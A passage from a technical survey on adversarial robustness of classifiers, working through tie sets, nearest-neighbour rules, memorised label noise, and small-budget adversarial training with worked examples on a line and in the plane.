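The shift would make predictions worse in a region where η is exactly 0.4. The vote share there fluctuates around the new threshold, so the stripes return, and this time they also lower accuracy because label 0 is right for 60% of the inputs. The shift therefore makes sense only if the data are more likely to contain wide regions with η = 0.5 than with η = 0.4. This may be true if some of the labels were decided by fair coin flips, but there is no general reason to expect it.

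Finally, k has to grow with the training set. With k fixed at 400 and 10 million examples, the expected number of drops below 40% rises to 13. The proof by Wang and colleagues for fixed k also applies to the shifted rule, because it shows that unanimous groups of both classes occur. But k can grow much more slowly than in their result for large k. On the mixed interval, a multiple of log n is enough. With 1,000 neighbours and 10 million examples, the probability of any exception is below 0.01%.

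### Removing doubtful training examples

Wang and colleagues propose cleaning the training set and then applying the ordinary one-nearest-neighbour rule. Their method takes a vote among the neighbours of each training example and accepts the majority label only if its share of the vote exceeds 1/2 by more than Δ. It marks an example if this label matches the example's own and every other example within distance r gets the same result. It then keeps the largest subset of the training set that includes all marked examples and in which examples with opposite labels are more than r apart.

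Their robustness guarantee again covers only regions where η is clearly above or below 1/2, but a rough count suggests that the method would do well on the mixed interval. Every change of label in the tie set requires an empty gap of width r, which removes about nr/8 examples that could otherwise stay. An extra pair of changes would enlarge the set only where one class happens to outnumber the other by more than this, and such chance surpluses grow only like √n. For large n, the largest permissible set should therefore have a single change of label, usually well inside the tie set, which gives an adversarial risk close to 0.275.

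In their experiments, they set Δ to 0.45, so a vote counted only if more than 95% of the neighbours agreed. They compared the method with ordinary nearest neighbours and with versions that added adversarial examples to the training set. When the adversary knew the classifier, the method did best at every attack size on two data sets, an artificial one in two dimensions and one for predicting the age of abalones from seven measurements. On the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks but more accurate under large ones. These tests measure resistance to particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower the figures.

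### Memorised label noise

Neural networks often interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. The one-nearest-neighbour rule does this by construction. In a tie set, about half of the training labels disagree with any fixed classifier. Most research on interpolation studies a milder case, in which every input has a true class but each training label is wrong with some probability q.

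Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, gave conditions under which interpolating such labels guarantees a high adversarial risk. Suppose that M balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains at least c₂/M, and that all inputs in the same ball have the same true class. If the training set has at least

(M/(q·c₂)) × log(M/δ)

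examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least c₁ at budget 2ρ. The reason is that, with this much data, each ball probably contains a mislabelled example, and no input in the ball is more than 2ρ away from it. For example, if 100 equally likely balls cover all the data and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 76,000 examples make every input vulnerable with 95% probability.

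They tested the idea on an artificial problem made from two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was a copy of one image with random noise added to its pixels, and they flipped a fraction of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the network couldn't memorise the flipped labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With stronger noise it memorised them, and for a range of flip rates the test error remained close to zero while the error under attack rose considerably. In the network's internal representation, most of the successful adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples. There were far fewer successful adversarial examples early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

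Adversarial training reduced the memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. Ordinary training fitted all of these labels, but an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. At least 7,500 images had random labels, so the network must still have fitted most of the wrong ones. In their other experiments, robust training also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels, which lowered accuracy on similar test images.

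The condition that each ball contains a single class is hard to check in practice. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) removed it in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the support of the data. With at least (8N/q) × log(2N/δ) training examples, every interpolating classifier has, with probability at least 1 − δ, adversarial risk of at least 1/4 at budget ρ. Paleka and Sanyal measure errors against the true classifier.

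If a distribution lies entirely in the tie set, any labelling can be the true one and q is 1/2. A budget of 0.1 then gives N = 20, and the theorem requires about 2,100 examples for 95% confidence. The nearest-neighbour rule becomes vulnerable with far fewer examples, but the theorem applies to every method that fits the training labels.

In high dimensions, the theorem requires far more data than anyone has. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to explain the vulnerability that networks already show after training on 50,000 MNIST images. A better proof wouldn't help without further assumptions. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they show that some classifier can interpolate exponentially many noisy examples and still have an adversarial risk close to zero. This is possible because the examples are far apart and each wrong label can be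 confined to a tiny region.

The harm from memorised noise depends on how the learning method labels the area around a mislabelled example. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in the plane. One type of classifier gives the wrong label only to a very short interval around each mislabelled example, so an adversary can push few inputs into it. Another type gives the wrong label to a T-shaped region, with a narrow stem on the line and a wide head in the empty space above it. The adversary can then push many correctly labelled inputs off the line and into the head. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that neural networks behave more like the second type, but they only conjecture a guarantee for simple networks.

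The location of wrong labels also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to interpolate human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, of which about 9% and 40% respectively were wrong. On both datasets, the human errors reduced robustness less than the same proportion of random errors, and on CIFAR-10 the network was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. The mislabelled images tended to be unusual, with few similar images nearby for an adversary to exploit. By the same reasoning, a tie in a sparse region would expose fewer inputs than the tie on the mixed interval, which holds half of the data.

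Later work supports the link between memorised noise and fragility. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that overfitting noise can make the adversarial risk extremely large even when the true model is robust. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes how Xu and colleagues separated unusual training examples into benign and harmful ones and found that memorising the benign ones improved ordinary accuracy but did little for robustness. It also reports that Dong and colleagues trained networks to memorise adversarial examples with completely random labels, although whether training converged depended on the adversarial training algorithm.

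## Adversarial training with a small budget

Unlike nearest-neighbour rules, adversarial training distinguishes between the labellings of a tie set, because it chooses the classifier by minimising the adversarial risk. Among Bayes classifiers, this risk is lowest for the one with the smallest nonlocal perimeter, as the decomposition by Bungert and colleagues implies. On the mixed interval, a single threshold therefore has a lower adversarial risk than stripes.

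The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk need not be a Bayes classifier, because the benefit of a smaller perimeter can outweigh a few extra errors. As the budget shrinks, the perimeter matters less, and its benefit can outweigh only tiny increases in the standard risk. Bungert and Stinson proved that, under a condition on the Bayes classifier, adversarial training with a very small budget produces something close to the Bayes classifier with the least perimeter, as one would expect. The mixed interval doesn't meet that condition, and the result fails there.

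### The perimeter when the budget vanishes

If both densities are continuous and the classifier has a smooth boundary, its nonlocal perimeter approaches the integral of p0 + p1 along the boundary as ε tends to zero. In the plane, this is the length of the boundary weighted by the density of the data at each point. On the line, the boundary consists of separate points, and the limit is the sum of p0 + p1 over them.

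The densities may also jump at the boundary, so that p0 and p1 have different values on its two sides. Bungert and Stinson show that the weight is then the smallest of these sums:

- p0 on the side with label 0, plus p1 on the side with label 1
- p0 plus p1, both on the side with label 0
- p0 plus p1, both on the side with label 1

Leaving the boundary in place gives the first sum. Moving it by ε to one side or the other gives the other two, since both strips then lie on the same side of the jump. The limit allows these moves because they shrink to zero with ε.

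Bungert and Stinson use Gamma-convergence, a kind of limit designed for minimisation problems. Here, a sequence of classifiers approaches A if the volume of the region where they disagree with A tends to zero. Gamma-convergence of the perimeters means that along any sequence approaching A, the perimeters cannot converge to less than the limiting perimeter of A, and that along at least one such sequence, called a recovery sequence, they converge to that value. If a sequence of minimisers converges, its limit therefore minimises the limiting problem. Computing the limit for each fixed classifier would not guarantee this. For the threshold at −1 on the mixed interval, it would give 5/16 instead of 3/16.

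Bungert and Stinson assume that the inputs come from a bounded region, that the densities are bounded and don't oscillate without limit, and that p0 + p1 stays above some positive constant throughout the region. The last assumption excludes ties where there is no data. Under these assumptions, they also show that if the classifiers' perimeters stay bounded as the budget shrinks, which rules out ever finer stripes, then a subsequence of the classifiers converges to one with a boundary of finite length.

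### The source condition

Their Theorem 2.5 concerns sequences of classifiers that minimise the adversarial risk at smaller and smaller budgets. If the source condition holds, every such sequence has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier with the least limiting perimeter.

The extra condition is necessary because a recovery sequence may lower the perimeter at the expense of accuracy. Subtract the lowest possible standard risk from the adversarial risk and divide by ε. What remains is

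(excess standard risk) / ε + nonlocal perimeter.

Moving a boundary by ε typically adds an amount of order ε to the standard risk. After the division, this is as large as the change in the perimeter, so it doesn't disappear in the limit.

The source condition requires that some Bayes classifier with the least limiting perimeter has a recovery sequence that differs from it on a set whose volume shrinks faster than ε, which makes the extra errors negligible. A smooth boundary and continuous densities are enough, because the Bayes classifier itself can then serve as the recovery sequence. Bungert and Stinson write that, without such a condition, the step they need is "potentially even false".

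### Testing the theorem on the mixed interval

A single threshold on the mixed interval has a limiting perimeter of 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 everywhere else in the tie set. The solution of the limiting problem is therefore the classifier that gives label 1 to the whole tie set. Bungert and Stinson conclude that the imbalance between the classes "favors class 1".

At an actual budget, the extra errors change the ranking. The following figures are in units of ε/16 and hold for small ε.

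| Threshold | Excess standard risk | ε × nonlocal perimeter | Adversarial risk above 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 − ε | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Anywhere from −1 + ε to 1 − ε | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 + ε | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The threshold at −1 − ε gives the limiting value of 3/16. It has the smallest perimeter in the table, but it also mislabels all class-0 inputs between −1 − ε and −1, which raises the adversarial risk by more than the smaller perimeter lowers it. The lowest adversarial risk in the table is 1/4 + ε/4, and every threshold at least ε inside the tie set attains it.

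No classifier of any shape does better. The proof pairs class-0 inputs at x with class-1 inputs at x + s, where s is slightly below 2ε. The adversary can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of them. The adversarial risk is therefore at least the total weight of the pairs. For every x between −1 − s and 1, class 0 has weight at least 2/16 at x and class 1 has weight at least 2/16 at x + s. This gives the pairs a total weight of (2 + s) × 2/16, which approaches 1/4 + ε/4 as s approaches 2ε. The argument holds for every budget up to 1/2.

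Adversarial training thus does not favor the threshold at −1 over the others. As the budget shrinks, its solutions can converge to any threshold from −1 to 1, depending on which of the equally good thresholds one picks at each budget.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2.5, because the source condition fails. The only Bayes classifier with a limiting perimeter of 3/16 is the one with its threshold at −1. A sequence of thresholds reaches that value only if it stays at least about ε to the left of −1. If a sequence differs from this classifier by a volume that shrinks faster than ε, the adversary can still flip nearly all correctly labelled inputs within ε of −1 on both sides, and the perimeter stays near 5/16 or above. Bungert and Stinson say when stating the theorem that a sufficiently smooth boundary is enough for the source condition. The boundary here is a single point, which is as smooth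 as a boundary can be, so the example shows that the continuity of the densities, which they add later in the paper, matters too.

A weaker condition in the same paper does hold. It requires only that some Bayes classifier with a finite perimeter has a suitable recovery sequence, and a fixed threshold at 0 qualifies. The condition guarantees that the solutions of adversarial training have convergent subsequences, but not that the limits have the least perimeter.

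The preference for −1 also disappears if the densities are continuous. Suppose that just to the left of −1, p0 falls from 3/16 to 2/16 and p1 rises from 0 to 2/16 along a steep ramp, with a similar ramp to the right of 1. Every threshold in the tie set, including the one at −1, then has a limiting perimeter of 4/16. The source condition holds, and the theorem correctly excludes classifiers with more than one boundary but does not determine where the boundary lies. The same is true of Bungert and Stinson's symmetric variant.

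A stronger penalty on the perimeter can make the preference for class 1 real. Bungert and Stinson also consider minimising the standard risk plus α times the nonlocal perimeter, with α fixed as ε shrinks, and they need no source condition for this problem. On the mixed interval, a threshold at −1 − ε adds 3ε/16 in errors and 3α/16 in perimeter, whereas an interior threshold adds 4α/16, so the threshold at −1 − ε is better once α exceeds 3ε. Ordinary adversarial training does not meet this condition, because there α equals ε.

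The same balance between errors and perimeter undermines another remark in the paper. Bungert and Stinson say that adversarial training lowers its objective by moving the boundary in advance to a more stable place. In their illustration, class 1 is spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0 and class 0 over the interval from 0 to 1. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, moving the threshold from 0 by a distance δ larger than ε halves the perimeter but raises the adversarial risk from ε to (δ + ε)/2.

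### What determines the position on a line

Moving a threshold slightly to the right protects the class-0 inputs at distance ε to its left and exposes the class-1 inputs at distance ε to its right. Well inside the tie set, both groups have weight 2/16 per unit of length, so the adversarial risk stays the same. Adversarial training therefore limits the number of boundaries on the mixed interval but doesn't determine where the remaining one goes.

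As with the tied blood-test reading, the choice of threshold determines which class has most of the errors. If class 1 is patients with a disease, then with a threshold at −0.9, missed patients make up 1.25% of everyone tested and false alarms make up 23.75%. A threshold at 0.9 swaps these figures.

A small change to the example is enough to determine the best threshold. If class 1 is slightly more common than class 0 throughout the middle interval, moving the threshold to the right adds slightly more adversarial risk than it removes, so the best threshold is −1 + ε. If class 0 is slightly more common, the best threshold is 1 − ε. But when class 1 is 1% more common, moving the threshold from −1 + ε to 1 − ε changes the adversarial risk by only about 0.002.

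Differences in density have a similar effect. Where the classes are evenly mixed, a threshold adds to the risk half the probability that an input lies within ε of it, so it is best placed at the center of the interval of width 2ε that has the least probability. Suppose the weight of each class in the tie set is 3/16 to the left of 0 and 1/16 to the right. A threshold at least ε from both ends of the right-hand part then adds 2ε/16 to the risk, compared with 6ε/16 for one similarly placed on the left.

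### How much data a small budget needs

All of this assumes that the distribution is known. In a training set, the numbers of examples from the two classes differ by chance, and adversarial training may add boundaries to fit these differences. Relabelling a stretch in the middle of the tie set adds two boundaries, which raises the true adversarial risk by ε/2, or 0.05 at a budget of 0.1. The relabelling lowers the risk measured on the training set only if a chance surplus of one class outweighs this increase.

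For a stretch of length 1, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the training set. This is 0.05 for 100 examples and 0.005 for 10,000. At a budget of 0.1, extra boundaries may therefore lower the training loss with 100 examples, but practically never with 10,000. At a budget of 0.001, two boundaries add only 0.0005 to the loss, which is well below the standard deviation even with 10,000 examples, so extra boundaries can still lower the loss. By this rough estimate, adversarial training suppresses stripes only if n is large compared with 1/ε².

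Bungert and Stinson also prove a convergence result for perimeters computed on n randomly drawn points. It requires the budget to shrink more slowly than the typical gap between points, which in three or more dimensions is of order (log n / n)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With a million points in ten dimensions, this expression is about 0.33 for a region of unit size, so a budget well above it is not small. Their model gives each point the correct proportion of each class instead of one randomly drawn label, so the chance surpluses described above don't occur.

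### A strip that narrows in the middle

In two dimensions, the perimeter can determine the position of the boundary even if the data are spread evenly. In one example, inputs are uniformly distributed over the region between the horizontal axis and the curve y = 1 + x², for x from −2 to 2. Inputs to the left of x = −1 have class 0, and those to the right of x = 1 have class 1. Between these lines, each class has probability 1/2 at every point. The adversary has to stay inside the region.

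The boundary of any Bayes classifier must separate the left part from the right part, so it must run from the bottom edge to the top edge. A vertical cut at x has length 1 + x², which is 1 at x = 0, 1.25 at x = 0.5 and 2 at either end of the tie set. A slanted or curved cut can't be shorter than 1 either, because the top edge is nowhere lower than 1. The vertical cut at x = 0 is therefore the unique shortest boundary.

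The cut at x = 0 is straight, and the densities do not jump near it, although they do at x = −1 and x = 1. The source condition therefore holds, and by Theorem 2.5 the solutions of adversarial training converge to the classifier that changes its label at x = 0. The classes are just as evenly mixed at x = 0.5, so the preference for x = 0 comes entirely from the shape of the region.

Choosing the best place for the cut reduces the risk only slightly. The tie set holds 2/7 of the data, and the lowest possible standard risk is 1/7. At a budget of 0.1, the cut at x = 0 adds about 0.011 to this risk, and the cut at 0.5 adds about 0.013. Moving the cut from 0 to 0.1 adds only about 0.0001, so a training method that finds the minimum only approximately could easily place the cut some distance from it.

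### Uniform convergence outside the tie set

Theorem 2.5 measures closeness by volume. A trained classifier could be close to the Bayes classifier in this sense and still mislabel a tiny region far from the Bayes classifier's boundary, which an adversary could exploit. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, therefore use the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point of either set to the other set. A single point far from the other set can make this distance large.

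Morris and Murray assume that the densities p0 and p1 are continuous and bounded, and they allow ties, which are points where p0 equals p1. The smallest Bayes classifier gives label 1 only where p1 exceeds p0, and the largest also gives label 1 to all ties. Morris and Murray show that, within any bounded region and for any positive distance, a small enough budget guarantees two properties of every solution of adversarial training. The solution gives label 1 to every point deeper than that distance inside the set that the smallest classifier labels 1. It gives label 1 to no point farther than that distance from the set that the largest classifier labels 1.

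The proof compares a solution A with a modified version of it. Suppose p0 exceeds p1 by more than δ throughout a ball, but A gives label 1 to some points there.

1. Relabelling a ball of radius R as class 0 lowers the standard risk by at least δ times the volume of the wrongly labelled part. It raises the perimeter term by at most a constant times R^(d−1)·ε, because the only new boundary is the surface of the ball.
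2. Since A already minimises the adversarial risk, the relabelling can't lower it. The wrongly labelled part must therefore have a volume of at most a constant times R^(d−1)·ε/δ.
3. Morris and Murray repeat this argument on smaller balls, which they choose so that little of A lies near the surface. Each round improves the bound by another factor of ε.
4. After d further rounds, the points within ε of A take up less volume in the remaining ball than a ball of radius ε. A single point of A near the centre would already take up that much, so there can't be any.

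The argument requires ε to be at most a constant times R·δ^(d+1). Near a tie, δ is small, so the result applies only to extremely small budgets. In the plane, halving δ reduces the permitted budget by a factor of eight. At an exact tie, δ is zero and the argument gives no result. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out stripes inside a tie set, although the perimeter results of Bungert and Stinson do. The theorem also doesn't constrain the labels where there are no data, since those places count as ties.

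As the budget ε shrinks to zero, the solutions converge to a single Bayes classifier if the Hausdorff distance between the smallest and largest Bayes classifiers is zero. A sufficient condition is that p0 − p1 has a continuous gradient that stays away from zero wherever p0 and p1 are equal, which confines the ties to a thin surface. Under this condition, Morris and Murray prove that the Hausdorff distance from the solutions to the Bayes classifier is at most of the order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the dimension. In the plane, reducing this bound tenfold requires a budget 10,000 times smaller. They expect the true distance to be proportional to ε and attribute the slow rate to crude volume estimates in their proof.

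### Random perturbations in place of an adversary

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. As a compromise, Robey and colleagues proposed probabilistically robust learning in 2022. Their method replaces the adversary with random perturbations, for example by drawing points uniformly from within ε of the input. An input counts as an error if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction p of its perturbed copies.

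Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *It Begins with a Boundary* that this criterion ignores the label the classifier gives the unperturbed input. Take the earlier example with class 0 at −1 and class 1 at 1, and let ε be 0.5 and p be 0.1. Suppose a classifier changes its label at 0 but also gives label 1 to an interval of width 0.05 around −1. It mislabels half of the data, but only 5% of the perturbed copies of −1 land in the interval, so the criterion counts no errors. The paper illustrates the same problem in the plane, where a thin spike of the wrong label reaches a data point.

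Their repair keeps the standard risk and adds a probabilistic perimeter, which is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but mislabels more than a share p of its perturbed copies. An input now counts as an error if the classifier mislabels either the input or too many of its copies.

On the mixed interval, the two versions can rank the labellings of the tie set in opposite orders. The table compares a single threshold at 0 with extremely fine stripes at ε = 0.1.

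| Criterion | Threshold at 0 | Very fine stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| Original version, p = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Repaired version, p = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Original version, p = 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.015 |
| Repaired version, p = 0.6 | 0.25 | about 0.26 |

Both versions reject the stripes when p = 0.1, but the original version strongly favors them when p = 0.6. About half of the copies of a tied input fall on the wrong label, which is below the permitted 60%, so nearly every tied input counts as correct, including those the classifier mislabels. The repaired version can't fall below the lowest possible standard risk of 0.25. Few people would choose such a large p, but the result shows that the original flaw affects more than isolated data points.

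The repaired version still leaves some ties unbroken. In the preprint of the paper, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) consider two inputs of opposite classes that are close enough for their perturbed copies to overlap. On the line, this happens for the inputs at −1 and 1 if ε is 1.5. The overlap runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and contains a third of each input's copies. If each label gets half of the overlap, one sixth of each input's copies receive the wrong label. Since this is below p = 0.3, the criterion counts no errors, whether the overlap is divided into two solid blocks or a thousand stripes.

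The cause is the hard cut-off at p. Bungert and colleagues also study a graded penalty, which equals min(t/p, 1) when a share t of the copies of a correctly labelled input have the wrong label. They prove that this criterion always has a minimiser, which they couldn't show for the hard cut-off. In the example, any equal division of the overlap now gives a loss of 0.56, and giving all of it one label gives a loss of 0.5. The graded penalty therefore eliminates the stripes, but also the threshold at 0, which divides the overlap equally too. If p is 1/3 or more, every division of the overlap gives the same loss, and the stripes are minimisers again.

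As p tends to zero, the lowest value of the graded criterion converges to the lowest adversarial risk. Proving that the classifiers themselves converge is harder, and Bungert and colleagues do so by assuming that any set of nearby points that contains data with positive probability also receives perturbed copies with positive probability. A finite training set with evenly spread perturbations violates this assumption, because the copies almost never land exactly on another training example.

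## Four labelled points and the empty space around them

The convergence theorems for small budgets don't determine the labels of places without data, which make up nearly the whole space when the data are a finite set of points. Bungert and colleagues give an example with four points in which an adversary can gain a great deal from this empty space.

Scaled to convenient numbers, the points are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and each holds a quarter of the data. The first two have class 1 and the other two have class 0, so neighbouring corners of the square, which are 2 apart, have different classes. Every other location in the plane is a tie because it has no data. Distances are measured in a straight line, and the adversary can move an input by strictly less than the budget.

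Any classifier that labels the four points correctly has a standard risk of zero. The first three classifiers in the table do so, and the last one ignores the input.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, budget up to 1 | Adversarial risk, budget above 1 and up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the nearest data point | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct at the four points, opposite of the nearest point's label elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
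| Label 1 at the two class-1 points only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Label 1 everywhere | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the nearest-point rule, the label changes only on the two axes. Each data point is at distance 1 from both axes, so the adversary must move it by more than 1 to change its label. The second classifier agrees with this rule on all the data points but disagrees with it almost everywhere else. It gives the wrong label right next to every data point, so even the smallest move produces an error.

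Once the budget exceeds 1, no classifier has a risk below 1/2, because the inputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1) can both reach (1, 0), and the other two can both reach (−1, 0).

### The smallest and largest solutions

A classifier has zero adversarial risk at a budget of 1 exactly when it gives the correct label to the whole open disc of radius 1 around each data point. The smallest set A that satisfies this consists of the two class-1 discs, and the largest is the whole plane except the two class-0 discs. The infinitely many sets between these two also have zero risk, because labels outside the four discs don't affect the risk. The discs fill 79% of the square that runs from −2 to 2 in both directions. The remaining 21%, and everything outside the square, can be labelled in any pattern, including stripes.

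Smaller budgets leave more of the space free. At a budget of 0.5, the discs fill 20% of the square, and at 0.1 they fill less than 1%. Adding dimensions also leaves more of the space free. If we put data points at all 1,024 corners of the corresponding cube in ten dimensions, with neighbouring corners in different classes, the balls of radius 1 fill 0.25% of the cube from −2 to 2.

These free labels matter if the adversary has a larger budget than the one used in training. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label within 0.5 of each data point and the opposite of the nearest point's label everywhere else. Its adversarial risk is zero at a budget of 0.5, so adversarial training at that budget does not favour the nearest-point rule over it. At any larger budget, its risk is 1, while the nearest-point rule's risk stays at zero up to a budget of 1.

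### An adversary confined to the data

An adversary that can move inputs only to places where data occur, like the weaker one in the earlier example with inputs at −1 and 1, would miss this weakness. With a budget of up to 2, it can't move any of the four inputs to another data point, so the second classifier in the table has a risk of 0 against it instead of 1. That classifier would pass a robustness test that used only other real inputs.

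The confinement comes from how one defines the worst case. Mathematicians often ignore sets of measure zero when they take a maximum. If the data distribution is the measure, the whole empty space has measure zero, so the maximum ignores it. Bungert and colleagues instead use a reference measure that gives weight to everything within the adversary's reach, such as the data distribution plus a Gaussian. The maximum then ignores only sets without area, such as a single mislabelled location. They prove that one can relabel these sets so that an unrestricted adversary can't exploit them either.

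### Combining two solutions

The solutions to the four-point problem are easy to list, and they include a smallest and a largest. Bungert and colleagues prove that smallest and largest solutions exist much more generally, including when the lowest adversarial risk is above zero. The main step of the proof compares two classifiers A and B with their union and their intersection.

Take an input of class 0, which the adversary wants to move to a location with label 1. If the input can reach a location that lies in both A and B, the adversary succeeds against A, B, the union and the intersection. If it can reach the union but not the intersection, the adversary succeeds against the union and against at least one of A and B. The successes against the union and the intersection together therefore never outnumber those against A and B. The same argument works for class 1 with the complements of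 the sets. Averaging over the data gives

R^ε(A ∪ B) + R^ε(A ∩ B) ≤ R^ε(A) + R^ε(B).

If A and B both have the lowest possible risk m, the right-hand side is 2m. Neither term on the left can be below m, so both must equal m. The union and the intersection of two solutions are therefore solutions too.

To find the largest solution, Bungert and colleagues take a sequence of solutions whose size under the reference measure approaches the maximum, and form their union. If this union did not contain some other solution, adding that solution would give one larger than the maximum. The largest solution is therefore unique, apart from differences of measure zero, and a similar argument gives the smallest. On the mixed interval at a budget of 0.1, for example, the smallest solution changes its label at 0.9 and the largest at −0.9.

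### Opening and closing a set

Two operations from image processing, opening and closing, remove details too small to protect any input. The opening of A is the union of all open balls of radius ε that fit inside A. This removes spikes, specks and stripes of label 1 too narrow to contain such a ball. The closing of A does the same for label 0, so it fills narrow gaps in A.

Neither operation can raise the adversarial risk at budget ε. A class-1 input is safe only if the whole ball around it has label 1. The opening keeps every such ball, so all safe class-1 inputs stay safe. It also removes part of A, which cannot make it easier for the adversary to move class-0 inputs into A. The same argument applies to the closing, with the classes swapped.

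On the mixed interval, the classifier with alternating cells of width 0.02 has an adversarial risk of 0.54 at a budget of 0.1. A ball of radius 0.1 is an interval of length 0.2, which doesn't fit into any cell. The opening therefore removes all the label-1 cells except the last, which borders the outer interval with label 1. This leaves a single threshold at 0.98, with a risk of 0.29. The closing leaves a single threshold at −0.98, with a risk of 0.28. Both risks are far below 0.54 but slightly above the minimum of 0.275.

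If A is a solution, so are its opening and closing, and Bungert and colleagues show that every set between them is too. In the four-point problem, this applies to the nearest-point rule, which gives label 1 to two opposite quadrants. At a budget of 1, the opening rounds off the corners of these quadrants at the origin, and the closing rounds off the corners of the other two. This leaves a small region with four curved sides around the origin, where any labels are optimal.

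### How smooth a solution can be

Bungert and colleagues use the space between the opening and the closing to construct a solution with a smooth boundary. They prove that for straight-line distance and any budget above zero, there is a solution whose boundary is locally the graph of a differentiable function. Over a short distance h, its slope changes by at most a constant times the cube root of h. The theorem holds for every data distribution they consider, including distributions on a finite set of points.

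The theorem guarantees one smooth solution, but others can be as irregular as the free labels allow, and a training method could end up with any of them. The four points show that Bungert and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write in their introduction that the adversary always enforces regular decision boundaries. They later note that irregular solutions can exist.

The boundary's smoothness is also limited. In the four-point problem at a budget of 1, no boundary can be touched at every point from either side by a disc of radius ε. If label 1 connects the two class-1 discs through the middle, it has to pass between the two class-0 discs, which are only 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, apart. A disc in this gap has a radius of at most about 0.41. The same limit applies if label 0 passes through the middle instead.

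### Pseudo-certifiable robustness

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri studied a closely related property in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2021). They call a classifier certifiably robust at a location if the whole ball of radius ε centred there has the same label. No classifier that uses both labels can be certifiably robust everywhere, because the condition fails near the boundary. Pseudo-certifiable robustness requires only that the location belong to some ball of radius ε with a single label. The location may lie at the edge of that ball, so this condition can hold right up to the boundary.

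Their original theorem stated that, for common distances, some adversarial Bayes classifier has this property at every location, whatever its label. The four points are a counterexample. Awasthi and colleagues allow moves of exactly ε, so let the budget be 0.9. Some classifiers have zero adversarial risk, and each of them correctly labels the discs of radius 0.9 around the data points. Suppose one of them gives the origin label 1.

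1. Some disc of radius 0.9 must contain the origin and have label 1 throughout. Its centre c is at most 0.9 from the origin.
2. This disc can't overlap the class-0 discs, so c is more than 1.8 from both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The squares of these two distances must add up to more than 6.48.
3. For any c, the two squares add up to 2|c|² + 4, which is at most 5.62 here.

This is a contradiction, and by symmetry label 0 fails as well. The same happens at every budget between about 0.82 and 1.

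In *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi and colleagues report that the original definition contained an error. The corrected definition requires the ball only at locations with label 1. In the four-point problem, the two class-1 discs alone satisfy it.

To find a classifier with this property, they remove from A every location that fails the test. This is the same operation as the opening, but with closed balls, and they prove that it never raises the risk. The original paper added that a classifier without pseudo-certifiable robustness is typically not optimal. That claim depends on nearby data, because a speck of label 1 raises the risk only if an input of class 0 can reach it, and many specks in the empty space around the four points are out of reach.

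### The label of the nearest possible input

The support of a class is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. If the supports of the two classes don't touch, the nearest-point rule can be extended by giving each location the label of the class whose support is nearer. This rule labels the whole empty space and doesn't depend on a budget.

Let D be the distance between the two supports, and suppose an adversary moves an input of class 1 by a distance t.

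- The new location is at most t from the support of class 1, because the original input belongs to it.
- It is at least D − t from the support of class 0. Otherwise the original input would be less than D from that support.

If t < D/2, then t < D − t, so the label stays correct. The same holds for class 0, so the adversarial risk is zero at every budget below D/2. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any distance metric and any number of classes. In ordinary space, no classifier can have zero adversarial risk at a budget above D/2, because inputs of different classes near the closest points of the two supports can then reach the same midpoint.

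Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove essentially this result using a score. For two classes, the score is the distance to the support of class 0 minus the distance to the support of class 1, divided by D. Its sign gives the label. The score changes by at most 2/D per unit of distance, so a robust classifier doesn't need abrupt changes near the data. Their theorem also includes moves of exactly D/2, but such a move can bring the score to zero, which produces a tie. For example, if the inputs −1 and 1 belong to different classes, a move of D/2 can take either one to 0, where the score is zero.

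*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) extends the rule to classes that overlap. Its classifier follows the Bayes rule where there are data and elsewhere takes the Bayes label of the nearest point with data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri object to fixed budgets because some inputs lie much closer to the other class than others do. For instance, if inputs at 0 and 12 have class 0 and an input at 2 has class 1, the largest budget that all three can withstand is 1, which leaves the labels between 3 and 11 free. The nearest-support rule puts its second threshold at 7, so the input at 12 withstands any move of less than 5.

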